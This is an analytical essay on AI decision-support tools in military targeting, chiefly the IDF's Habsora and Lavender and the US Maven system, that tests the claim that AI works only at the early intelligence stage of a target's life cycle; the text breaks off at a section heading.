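# AI in the life cycle of a military target: intelligence gathering, corroboration and approval

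## What a military target is, and the claim that AI works only at the early stage

A military target is a person or object that an armed force considers for attack. A possible target normally goes through several stages before any strike, and this sequence is sometimes called the life cycle of a target. Analysts notice the target in the intelligence they collect and propose it to others. Officers then check the evidence, weigh the likely harm to civilians and decide whether to attack. Some possible targets are dropped along the way. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in this process, and the most disputed case is its use by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) in Gaza. IDF analysts work with Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel"), which suggests buildings and other objects to investigate, and with Lavender, which connects data about people suspected of belonging to armed groups.

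Supporters of the early-stage claim use it to defend AI targeting tools. They say that AI helps only with gathering intelligence, at the start of the life cycle, and that people check and approve everything afterwards. If they are right, the main objections to AI in targeting are much weaker.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim took its present form in an exchange between lawyers in April 2024. On 3 April the magazine *+972* published an investigation of Lavender, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. It reported that people spent about 20 seconds on each suggested target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. A day later Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *The 'Need' for Speed*, argued that work at this pace is hard to reconcile with the law, because officers who have no time to examine a target closely cannot take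 the precautions the law requires. They added that when a machine proposes targets faster than people can examine them, human judgement may become meaningless in practice.

Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli researchers, replied on the same law blog on 20 April in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*. They wrote that the IDF uses the Gospel and Lavender only for intelligence gathering, early in the "life cycle" of a target. The later stages include corroboration (testing a proposed target against evidence that could show it is wrong), oversight of the intelligence work, and review by legal advisers, who look at the facts as well as the lawfulness of an attack. Much of this happens in what Mimran and Dahan call a target room, where lawyers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers go over each suggestion and sometimes reject it.

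Mimran repeated the passage almost word for word in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, published in the Winter 2026 issue of *JUSTICE*, a magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists. The one change is that the 2024 sentence named the Gospel and Lavender, while the 2026 version covers the IDF's AI systems generally. The broader claim is harder to defend. The 2024 article also describes Fire Factory, an Israeli system that calculates how much ammunition a set of strikes needs and proposes when to carry them out, and neither task is intelligence gathering.

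Both versions rest on the IDF's own statements. Mimran's notes lead to a reply the IDF sent to the *Guardian* and a letter it wrote to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI), which had filed a freedom of information request. ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System* summarises the IDF's February 2024 answer as saying that a person independently examines the intelligence behind each recommendation and advises whether to approve the target, and that at least one other party separately reviews that decision. The military's lawyers added that its use of the system was fully lawful. ACRI was not satisfied and asked Israel's Attorney General to set up an independent outside investigation.

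Mimran has served in the reserves as an operational legal adviser to the head of Southern Command, the headquarters that runs the war in Gaza. He is therefore better placed than most commentators to know the procedure, but also less detached from it. He supports the claim with official statements, not first-hand observation, and in 2024 he and Dahan presented it as the IDF's "formal" stance, which "seems to address" the worry about speed. The claim is therefore good evidence of what the rules prescribe. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggested that both sides could be right, since the defenders describe how the process is meant to work and the officers who spoke to journalists describe how people used the tools in the first weeks of the war. Outsiders have had no means of testing this hypothesis directly. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* pointed out in 2024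 that the IDF would have to open its systems to inspection before anyone could fully judge the reports.

### What the law allows armed forces to attack

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, has separate tests for objects and for people. An object becomes a military objective when it makes an effective contribution to military action and when destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. An apartment block can meet this test while fighters use it as a command post and stop meeting it when they leave.

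Whether a person is a lawful target depends on their membership or conduct. In its public account *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) treats people as lawful targets if they belong to an organised armed group, such as the military wing of Hamas, or take a direct part in hostilities. Membership and participation are both hard to establish from a photograph or a telephone record, so identifying a target depends heavily on intelligence work.

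Three rules then govern the attack:

- Distinction: attackers must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at the military ones.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and must take constant care to spare civilians.

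*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the rules apply to each attack. An accurate list of targets therefore does not make every strike on it lawful. For example, a strike on a fighter may be unlawful if he is in a house full of children at the time.

### Decision-support systems and the people who use them

Habsora and Lavender are what specialists call AI decision-support systems. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these as tools that combine satellite images, sensor data, mobile phone signals and other sources, and present analyses, recommendations or predictions to the people who decide. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone switches it on.

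Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how a mistake leads to harm. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nobody is harmed until a person acts on it. The claim that AI works only at the early stage depends on that person. A system can also move between the two kinds depending on its settings. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself.

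Decision-support systems can also be used after the early stage of targeting. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the results, and they find current or near-term uses of decision support in every phase except the first. One of their examples is the Israeli system that reportedly alerts operators when a chosen person arrives at a given location. This is decision support because a person still decides what to do with the alert, but the alert comes shortly before any bombing.

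In the IDF's account, an intelligence analyst identifies a target, and an authorised intelligence officer must confirm that the object or person meets the definition of a target. An operational commander, after hearing from other professionals, later decides whether to give a second approval, which authorises an attack. Legal advisers assess whether the attack would be lawful, but they do not order it.

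Legal advisers do not necessarily see every file either. In a comment beneath Elliott's article, a former US military lawyer named Cox, who had worked on thousands of such reviews, wrote that not every target file requires legal review, although reviewing them all is the best practice where staffing allows. Cox was defending the IDF against the charge that too few lawyers meant too little care. His point also counts against any version of the early-stage claim in which a lawyer reviews every target. Mimran and Dahan themselves recommend a separate approval and an examination by legal advisers in every case.

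### The argument and its four premises

Mimran and Dahan make their claim in a few sentences and do not spell out the steps. As a full answer to the critics it would have to run roughly as follows:

1. The AI tools act only in the intelligence-gathering phase.
2. Later stages test what the tools produce, and do so independently.
3. The people who do the testing have the time to find mistakes and the will to reject targets.
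4. Legal and moral responsibility attaches to the later decision to attack.

Therefore the use of AI at the early stage adds little exposure, legal or moral.

The dispute over whether the tools stay within intelligence gathering is partly about facts. In its reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one, and described Lavender as "simply a database". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), which relies on press interviews with Israeli analysts, describes a system that gives each person a risk score and ranks people by it.

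The dispute is also about classification. Wood and colleagues separate software that processes intelligence, such as a program that translates and summarises intercepted speech, from software that nominates targets, or puts them forward for review. They place both Lavender and the Gospel in the second group. They observe that both kinds of software can make the same errors, but that a nomination lets people hand over more of the choice of whom to attack, and the way a screen presents it can incline them to accept it. If this is right, a tool used early in the process may still do much to determine the result. In the RUSI analysis, the author had at first considered the Gospel's role in the targeting cycle limited, but then found that the reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions.

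The IDF's central assurance about independent testing is that neither tool can be the "sole basis" for identifying a target. This is a weaker condition than independence, because an analyst can meet it by adding a second report that comes from the same intercepted call as the first. The IDF goes further for Habsora, requiring analysts to examine the validity of each suggestion themselves, using the sources behind it and, "to the extent additional sources are relevant", other information. This check is independent of the software, but it is independent of the underlying data only when the analyst uses new information, which the wording does not always require.

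The claim's supporters concede most on whether commanders have the time and willingness to check targets. Mimran and Dahan accept that rapid target generation, combined with a commander's limited time for review, raises a concern about the duty to take precautions. They call the report of 20-second checks alarming, if accurate. They also concede that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is hard to avoid in intense fighting. Mimran, Dahan and two co-authors had made much the same points two months earlier in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), while assuring readers that a commander must authorise every target. A signature required by a written procedure does not show how much thought went into the decision. The IDF's public account specifies who must carry out each check but gives no minimum time for any of them.

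The premise about responsibility has the strongest legal basis. The ICRC also holds that people, never the system, must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision, but it does not conclude that the tools matter little. Someone who launches an attack solely on the basis of a system's output is what the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp", and has not made the assessment the law requires. The duty of precautions also binds those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so a commander's responsibility does not obviously cancel that of an analyst who carelessly put a name forward.

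### Two senses of exposure

The word "exposure" in the conclusion can mean the risk of doing wrong, either by killing people who were not lawful targets or by causing civilian harm that nothing could justify. It can also mean the risk of being held responsible by a court, a military inquiry or public opinion. The two often differ. The IDF told the *Guardian* that commanders judge proportionality on the information available before a strike and not on its results, which is the accepted legal standard. A commander who reasonably relies on mistaken intelligence may therefore kill a family in their house without breaking any rule. Conversely, an officer who approves a target without reading the file has acted wrongly even if the target turns out to be a weapons store.

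If the tools do only preliminary work, and reviewers check that work independently, with enough time and a real willingness to reject it, fewer of the tools' errors will lead to strikes and the risk of doing wrong will fall. The premise about responsibility does not reduce this risk, because making a commander answerable for an error does not make civilians safer.

Even the risk of being held responsible may be low for reasons unrelated to the quality of the checks. *Beyond the Headlines* describes accountability for battlefield mistakes as "virtually nonexistent", with or without advanced technology, and gives this as a reason not to single out AI. A military could therefore use such tools for years without legal consequences, and the absence of consequences would be poor evidence that its later checks were working.

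## The stages of a target's life and the official targeting cycles

The claim that AI works only at the early stage depends on an agreed order of stages. Armed forces publish sequences of stages, but they use similar names for different things, and a task that comes early in one sequence may come late in another.

The life cycle of a target is the history of a single possible target, from when it is first noticed until it is struck or dropped from consideration. People often confuse it with three other sequences. The intelligence cycle answers a commander's questions. Collectors gather information, analysts interpret it, and the answer goes back to the commander. Most of these answers never lead to a strike. In the targeting cycle, a headquarters handles many targets in each round, and a single target may stay for several rounds or drop out in the first. The kill chain covers a single engagement,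 from detecting a target to checking what the attack did to it, and can be over in minutes.

### The US joint targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual for targeting when US military services operate together, divides the targeting cycle into six phases. A newer edition has replaced it, but the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), which sets out a ten-day course for targeting staff, uses the same names for the phases.

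In phase 1, the joint force commander sets objectives and issues guidance on priorities, the criteria for identifying targets, and who may validate targets or approve the final list on the commander's behalf.

Phase 2, target development and prioritisation, contains most of the intelligence work. Analysts usually start from a system, such as the enemy's fuel supply, and break it down into wells, refineries, pipelines and stores. They assess how much each part matters and how easily an attack could disable it, then build up information on individual targets. This phase also includes vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence, and validation, which checks whether striking the target would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims.

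In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists work out which weapons or other means could achieve the desired effect, how many they would need, and whether the option is feasible. They also prepare the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects.

In phase 4 the commander approves, rejects or amends a draft list of prioritised targets, and the staff assign forces to them. The commander normally hears a briefing that summarises the whole plan. The commander therefore approves a list, and the procedure does not require them to open each target's file. If the expected collateral damage from a strike exceeds set limits, the decision passes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

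Units plan and carry out their missions in phase 5. They are supposed to check that a planned target still matters and is still at the location recorded in its file. Phase 6, combat assessment, covers the damage to the target, the performance of the weapons, any collateral damage, and whether to attack again.

Although the phases are numbered, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the cycle as not "rigidly sequential", and staff may work on several phases at once.

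### Target lists and target files

A series of lists records a target's progress through this system. When analysts first propose an object or person for development, they add it to a list of target development nominations and open an electronic target folder. The folder is a set of linked web pages that holds intelligence, planning and legal information under a single identification code. Once the entry meets an intermediate standard of detail and passes a quality check, it moves to the candidate target list.

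Vetting may come next, and then a validation board or similar body considers the candidate. If the board validates it without conditions, it goes on the joint target list. If commanders may attack it only under certain conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions, it goes on the restricted target list. At this point the target is valid, but nobody has ordered a strike.

An organisation within the force, such as the air component, nominates a target to be struck in a particular period. The staff combine these nominations into a draft joint integrated prioritised target list, which the commander approves. The draft often contains more targets than the force can attack, so planners draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. The line doesn't guarantee that a target above it will be attacked or that one below it won't be. Units then receive their instructions in tasking orders,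 and mission reports and damage assessments record the results.

A separate no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stress that it is not a target list, because the places on it are not targets.

Vetting is a weaker barrier than the sequence of lists suggests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat it as optional and reserve it for targets that analysts could easily mischaracterise or that may have both civilian and military uses. They advise against vetting every target because the intelligence agencies could not cope with the work. The commander can still attack a target after an unfavourable reply. Pressure to hurry vetting also predates the current AI tools. *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), an earlier version of the Joint Chiefs' US standards for developing targets, already defined a timeframe for "expedited" vetting.

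Staff must also have a responsive and verifiable procedure for deleting targets from the lists, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective. The warning makes sense for a plan to disable a power grid, where several sites have to fail together, but it also gives planners a reason to keep a doubtful target on the list.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

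The procedure described so far is deliberate targeting, which works through known targets in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or become urgent, during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. It takes place inside phase 5 and has its own six steps, which many people call the kill chain:

1. Find: a sensor or a person detects something that may be a target. Staff decide whether it needs fast action, can wait for deliberate targeting, matches an existing plan, needs more observation, or is no target at all.
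2. Fix: analysts establish its exact position, confirm what it is, and estimate how long it will remain open to attack.
3. Track: sensors follow it. If they lose it, the staff go back to fixing it or even to finding it.
4. Target: operations staff validate it, check legal and other restrictions, estimate collateral damage and choose a weapon. A commander decides whether to attack.
5. Engage: the order goes to a crew or unit, which carries out the attack.
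6. Assess: staff make a first estimate of the result.

Dynamic targeting follows the same general standards as deliberate targeting, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know less detail about a dynamic target before they attack it. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may be able to perform the whole sequence alone, with much less coordination and a shorter approval process.

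Deliberate and dynamic targeting overlap. An "on-call" target, such as a mobile missile launcher, has a planned response but no scheduled time. Staff develop it deliberately over weeks and usually attack it dynamically when it appears. Crews also go through the dynamic steps with scheduled targets, mainly to confirm decisions others have already made.

### The NATO and Israeli versions

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the current edition, closely resembles the American system. It has candidate, joint, restricted and prioritised target lists, and a Target Validation Board. Its engagement sequence adds an "exploit" step between engaging and assessing, in which forces gather intelligence from what the attack uncovers.

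The two systems differ more in how they check targets. NATO removed all references to vetting from the 2021 edition because vetting is a national responsibility, so the vetting a target has passed may depend on which member state developed it. Validation also varies. The United States formally rejected a requirement for a gender adviser to review targets before validation, and said it would follow its own practice of review by intelligence, operations and legal staff. Officers in the same coalition could therefore use "validated" for targets that different kinds of staff had reviewed.

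The Israeli sequence, from analyst to authorised intelligence officer to operational commander, has fewer stages and is organised around people. The IDF separates intelligence analysis, which involves collecting and cross-referencing information and identifying potential targets, from target planning, which determines "if, how and when" to strike.

Under this division, the intelligence side judges whether a building meets the legal definition of a military objective, although the commander must weigh legal considerations again later. A tool used only in intelligence analysis can therefore influence that judgement.

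The IDF also uses "approval" for more than one decision. The assessment of proportionality comes after a target is approved for strike in one passage, but before an attack is approved in another. The passages are consistent if approving a target and approving a particular attack on it are separate decisions, as they are in the American lists. The IDF's public account does not name any lists, specify when an old identification lapses, or describe any assessment after a strike. The IDF may well have procedures for all of these, but outsiders cannot compare them with the American ones.

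The schemes match roughly as follows.

| Stage in the target's life | US deliberate targeting | US dynamic targeting | NATO | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Commander's guidance (phase 1) | Priorities issued in advance | Commander's intent, objectives and guidance | Intelligence Directorate procedure defining lawful targets |
| First notice and nomination | Nomination list and target folder (phase 2) | Find | Target discovery | Analyst examines a possible target |
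| Development | Candidate target list (phase 2) | Fix and track | Candidate target list | Analyst identifies the target |
| Vetting | Optional review by intelligence agencies (phase 2) | No separate step | Left to member states | Authorised intelligence officer |
| Validation | Joint or restricted target list (phase 2) | Start of the target step | Target Validation Board | Shared between that officer and the wider process |
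| Choice of weapon and collateral damage estimate | Capabilities analysis (phase 3) | Target | Collateral damage estimation | Assessments by other professionals |
| Approval | Approved prioritised list (phase 4) | End of the target step | Joint prioritised target list | Operational commander |
| Strike | Tasking order and mission (phase 5) | Engage | Engage | Strike, after precautions and a proportionality assessment |
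| Afterwards | Combat assessment (phase 6) | Assess | Exploit and assess | Not described publicly |

### One warehouse on two timetables

An invented example shows how much the timetable matters. An armed group keeps rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town, and the attacking force follows the American procedure.

In the first week, an analyst studying the group's supplies notices that lorries from known launch sites keep stopping at the warehouse. An AI tool may have flagged the pattern. She nominates the building and opens a folder. In the second week, colleagues add photographs, coordinates and a description of how the building works, and the building moves to the candidate target list. They also discover that a food trader rents the southern half, so the command asks for vetting.

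In the third week, the intelligence agencies reply that the rockets are probably in the northern half, but they are less sure about the rest. The validation board puts the warehouse on the restricted target list and allows an attack only at night, after the trader's workers have gone home. In the fourth week, the air component nominates it for a strike, but it falls below the cut line and the strike is deferred.

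The warehouse is nominated again in the fifth week. Specialists choose a small bomb for the northern end and estimate the collateral damage, and the commander approves a list that includes the warehouse. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US air tasking cycle needs 72 hours of lead time to plan and coordinate aircraft and crews, so parts of the plan may be three days old when the aircraft arrives. On the night of the mission, the crew sees tents in the yard, where displaced families have begun to sleep. The controller cancels the attack and the target goes back for review. A week later the families have left, the force strikes, and assessors find the northern half destroyed.

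Now suppose that nobody has ever listed the warehouse. At 2:00 p.m., a drone operator sees a vehicle that looks like a rocket launcher drive inside. By 2:04, analysts have the coordinates. By 2:07, they have confirmed that the vehicle is a launcher, and they think it will leave within half an hour. Operations officers validate the target, check that the building is not on the no-strike list and quickly estimate collateral damage. Nobody knows about the food trader, because finding out about him took a week in the first version. The commander on duty approves the attack at 2:15. An aircraft already overhead drops a bomb at 2:18, and by 2:20 the drone's camera shows that the roof is gone.

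On paper, the two versions have the same stages, except that the second lacks outside vetting. In the first, there was time for unwelcome facts to emerge, and they changed the outcome twice. The discovery of the trader led to the night-time restriction, and the sight of the tents stopped an approved attack. In the second, everyone from the drone operator to the commander relied largely on the same video. An AI tool that first picked out the warehouse would have done so at the earliest stage in both versions, but in the second, approval would have followed only fifteen minutes later.

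### Why targets return to earlier stages

The warehouse went back to review because its surroundings had changed. This is a normal part of targeting, since a target's status can change while its entry on a list stays the same, and an early check may be out of date by the time of the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore want intelligence agencies to have a chance to raise their concerns again before the commander decides, especially if considerable time has passed since validation.

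Targets can also return to the targeting cycle after an attack. Analysts estimate how long the enemy would need to repair a site, partly to judge when another attack might be necessary. The first damage report generally contains too little information to support recommending another attack, although commanders may authorise one after a confirmed miss.

Strikes can also produce new targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recount a September 2003 operation in Afghanistan in which an American gunship attacked a group outside a remote village and, according to the damage assessment, killed eight enemy fighters. The same evening a drone spotted about 25 Taliban fighters leaving through a valley, and staff used the sighting to plan further attacks. Some forces build this loop into their method. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) enhanced systems to augment High-Value Target (HVT) location* (Al Nahyan, 2019),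 a paper by an Emirati officer at a US Marine Corps school, describes the sequence find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse and disseminate. "Finish" means to kill or capture the target, and the last three steps turn what the operation uncovers into intelligence for the next one.

This kind of loop can correct mistakes or spread them. If assessors discover that a strike hit the wrong house, analysts can re-examine the source that identified it. But if assessors simply record the dead as fighters, the source will look more reliable than it is, and the error will also carry over into any tool that uses those records.

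### Three meanings of "early"

Supporters of the early-stage claim can mean three things when they call intelligence gathering "early". The work may happen long before a strike, it may be done by people who have no authority to order one, or its function may be to establish facts and leave the choice of action to others. The first nomination of the warehouse on the slow timetable was early in all three senses, but many other tasks are early in only one or two.

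The commander's guidance comes first and has the highest authority. If a commander loosens the criteria for identifying a rocket store, analysts and tools will apply the looser criteria from then on. Confirming a vehicle's identity from drone video is intelligence work, often done by junior staff, but in a dynamic attack it happens minutes before the bomb falls.

Mimran, Dahan and their co-authors, writing for the Lieber Institute, placed Fire Factory, the Israeli ammunition and scheduling system, in phases 2 and 3 of the targeting cycle. It therefore works before the commander's decision and cannot approve anything, but its work counts as planning under the IDF's own definitions.

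For urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving the authority to attack to the command post with the best information and direct contact with the crews. The person who approves the strike may then be only one level above the analyst who proposed it.

AI can also shorten the time between stages. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote the American admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that people would always make the final decisions, but that AI tools could reduce some processes from hours or days to seconds. They also suggest using such tools to shorten the 72-hour air tasking cycle. Their proposal would keep a human decision in the process but leave less time for anyone to notice a family's tents or a trader's lease.

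The IDF's assurance about Habsora and Lavender concerns only function and authority. It would be equally true whether an analyst consulted the tools six weeks or fifteen minutes before a strike.

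## What AI tools do in intelligence gathering, and whether they stay there

Testing the premise that AI acts only in intelligence gathering requires examining what the software takes in, what it produces and who uses the result. Most AI tools for intelligence work detect objects in images, combine records from different sources, score people or places, summarise text, or do several of these.

### Detecting objects in images

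An object detector draws boxes around objects in a photograph or video frame and gives each box a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Developers train it on images in which people have marked the objects. The analyst sees only the boxes with scores above a set threshold and accepts or corrects each label.

Armed forces collect far more imagery than people can review, so they want detectors. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of Maxar's pictures.

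A detector's accuracy depends on how closely a new scene resembles its training images. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that in early tests of the Pentagon's detectors, the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. It adds that the training images were mostly of deserts and that results were worse elsewhere. Those figures are old, but the weakness can return with a change of season. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm had got worse when the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

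Even when the label "truck" is correct, it describes the shape of an object, and the picture may not show whether the people inside are fighters or farm workers.

### Combining records from many sources

Militaries use "fusion" to mean combining records so that an analyst can see them together. The records may be satellite photographs, intercepted calls, informants' reports and captured documents. Software converts them to a common format, then links those that seem to concern the same person or place, for instance because the same telephone number appears in an intercept and an informant's report. It then produces a profile or a map with the linked records attached.

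Fusion saves a great deal of labour. Project Maven is the Pentagon's main AI programme for intelligence and targeting. CSIS reports that its first director, the retired Marine colonel Drew Cukor, said his staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. Staff could use the time saved for more careful analysis or for more targets.

A wrong link in fusion can do as much damage as a wrong judgement. Suppose a fighter gives his old phone to his brother. If the software keeps linking the number to the fighter, the brother's calls and movements will appear in the fighter's file. An analyst who checks the file against the original intercepts will find that they are all genuine, and may never notice that they concern someone else.

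### Scoring, and how a score becomes a list

A scoring tool uses recorded facts about a person or building to calculate a number for how closely they resemble known targets. Developers can write the rules themselves, or give the software examples that people have labelled "fighter" and "civilian" and let it find the attributes that separate the two groups. Elliott thinks that with Lavender, someone defines a Hamas member by a set of attributes and the software finds the people who match. His example of a poor definition is a man of fighting age with a connection to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus, which would include many clerks and relatives.

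To turn scores into a list, someone has to choose a threshold, the minimum score for a case to go forward. In an invented town of 100,000 adults, 2,000 are fighters. Suppose that 60 per cent of the fighters and 0.5 per cent of the civilians score 80 or more, and that 90 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of the civilians score 60 or more.

| | Threshold of 80 | Threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|
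| Fighters on the list | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Civilians on the list | 490 | 4,900 |
| Length of the list | 1,690 | 6,700 |
| Civilians as a share of the list | 29% | 73% |

Lowering the threshold adds 600 fighters and 4,410 civilians to the list, with the same software and data. If an area has F fighters and C civilians, and a share h of the fighters and a share f of the civilians score above the threshold, then civilians make up fC / (fC + hF) of the list. Where civilians greatly outnumber fighters, most of the list can be civilians even when f is small. An accuracy figure for a scoring tool therefore means little without the threshold and the make-up of the population.

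Whoever sets the threshold can consider more than the evidence. A headquarters that wants a hundred names a day can lower the threshold until it gets them. The officers who spoke to the press said that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, set Lavender's criteria and loosened them in the first weeks of the war, and that the system then listed about 37,000 men as potential targets. Elliott, who relays their account, notes that the criteria are unknown, so outsiders cannot estimate how many civilians such a list would contain.

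Moving a threshold has much the same effect as rewriting the commander's guidance on how to identify targets, but a technician can do it in a settings menu, and the change doesn't have to be recorded in any target's file. Showing analysts a ranked list with no threshold doesn't avoid the problem, because they will start at the top and the point where they run out of time will become the threshold.

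### Summarising text

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can summarize reports, transcripts or lists of detections, or answer questions about them. They build the text from likely sequences of words, so a summary can omit a qualification or add something that was in none of the source material. An informant's remark that a house "may have been" a meeting place in the spring can become a statement that the house is a meeting place.

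This function is also the hardest to confine to one stage. An analyst can ask for a summary of forty reports on a district and then, in the same window, ask which building to strike first. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that handles satellite imagery, said language models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. In a 2023 demonstration by Palantir, the data company that builds Maven's main software, an analyst questioned an assistant about the battlefield, received several proposed courses of action and began to carry one out from the same screen. Palantir still planned to build the features it was showing, but it presented summarising and planning as parts of one product.

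### Habsora and Lavender in the official account

The IDF first used Habsora in operations in 2021. By the IDF's account, Habsora fuses data and also does something close to scoring, since it picks out objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation". Elliott supposes that when several reports about a militant mention the same place, Habsora directs the analyst there, and that in Gaza this would very probably be the militant's family home.

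Lavender, in the same account, is a general-purpose database and only performs fusion. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt gives an example in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). Israeli intelligence intercepts a call from a suspected Hamas member's phone about a coming rocket attack, and an analyst looks the man up in Lavender, which returns all the data it holds on him. Schmitt adds that Habsora leaves the assessment of collateral damage to later stages, and that analysts can apparently see the raw intelligence behind its suggestions. He had no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF used either tool, and relied on IDF statements, media reports, his own experience of targeting and conversations with experts.

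The press accounts, mainly those in *+972*, agree with the IDF that the software brings together large amounts of intelligence and that a person then acts on the result. They differ from the official account on four points.

| Point in dispute | Officers quoted in the press | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produces | Recommendations of people to target | Cross-referenced records, and no list of confirmed operatives |
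| How officers treated its output | "As if it were a human decision" | Never a sufficient basis for making someone a target |
| Checks on the intelligence behind it | No requirement to examine the raw data | An analyst must identify the target and an authorised officer must approve it |
| Homes of suspected fighters | Habsora recommended attacks on them | Habsora suggests objects for research and issues no strike orders |

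The last disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a tool that suggests only objects can still suggest houses, which can lead analysts to the homes of particular people.

The early-stage claim depends most on what Lavender produces. If Lavender returns records only after an analyst enters a name, the analyst still chooses whom to investigate, but if it generates the names, it is making the nominations.

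Earlier Israeli statements make it harder to accept the official description as complete. Mimran, Dahan and their co-authors, writing for the Lieber Institute, report that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre revealed that an AI system was used in the 2021 Gaza operation to identify leaders of Hamas's missile units and anti-tank fighters. They add that the same tool produced 200 target options in the war that began in 2023, and that it does in seconds what would have taken many analysts weeks. Yet the IDF told the *Guardian* in 2024 that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives. Both statements could be true if the IDF had stopped using the system, or if "identify" in the denial meant an analyst's formal decision that someone is a target, which is how the IDF uses the word throughout its public account. In that second sense, the denial would not rule out software that finds and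 ranks the candidates.

The two sides also describe different periods. The IDF's account, last updated in October 2026, refers to regulations now in force, while the officers were talking mostly about the first weeks of the war in 2023. The officers' main complaint was that people approved the machine's choices as a formality, and the IDF's denial that the tools select targets "autonomously" does not address it.

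"Intelligence gathering" is a loose description of what Habsora and Lavender do. By the IDF's own account, they work on sources that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised, so in the American sequence they belong to target development in phase 2. If an analyst once recorded a taxi driver as a courier for an armed group, the tools will start from that entry. The IDF also says that the tools generate no intelligence an analyst could not otherwise have reached. This is true of each record, but the suggestion that one building out of thousands deserves attention is a new claim about that building.

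Schmitt accepts that the tools narrow what analysts see, but he considers this an advantage because removing apparently irrelevant material leaves more time for the rest. However, software that searches for military connections may also filter out evidence against striking a target, such as a food trader's lease on half a warehouse.

### The Maven Smart System

The main American system covers much more of a target's life cycle. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. Analysts, planners and commanders use the project's platform, the Maven Smart System, which displays intelligence on a shared map. According to CSIS, the version at US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

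The Pentagon's public demonstrations show an operator going through an entire strike on one screen. A detector marks a possible target with a yellow box. The operator selects it, and the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other forces that could attack it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The operator chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

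The best-known figure for Maven's effect is about staffing. Probasco reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. That cell is widely regarded as the most efficient in American history. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco later shortened the comparison to 20 people doing the work of 2,000, which is easy to mistake for a result from combat.

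The comparison comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets, with no civilians living nearby. It measures efficiency, so it doesn't show whether 20 people would catch as many mistakes as 2,000. The smaller group might catch more, since Probasco notes that the manual process left many openings for error, but it might also miss things that a clerk would once have noticed while copying a report.

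Army leaders hope to go further and have firing units make 1,000 decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. A 20-person cell working at that rate could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time.

### Tools that choose weapons and rank targets

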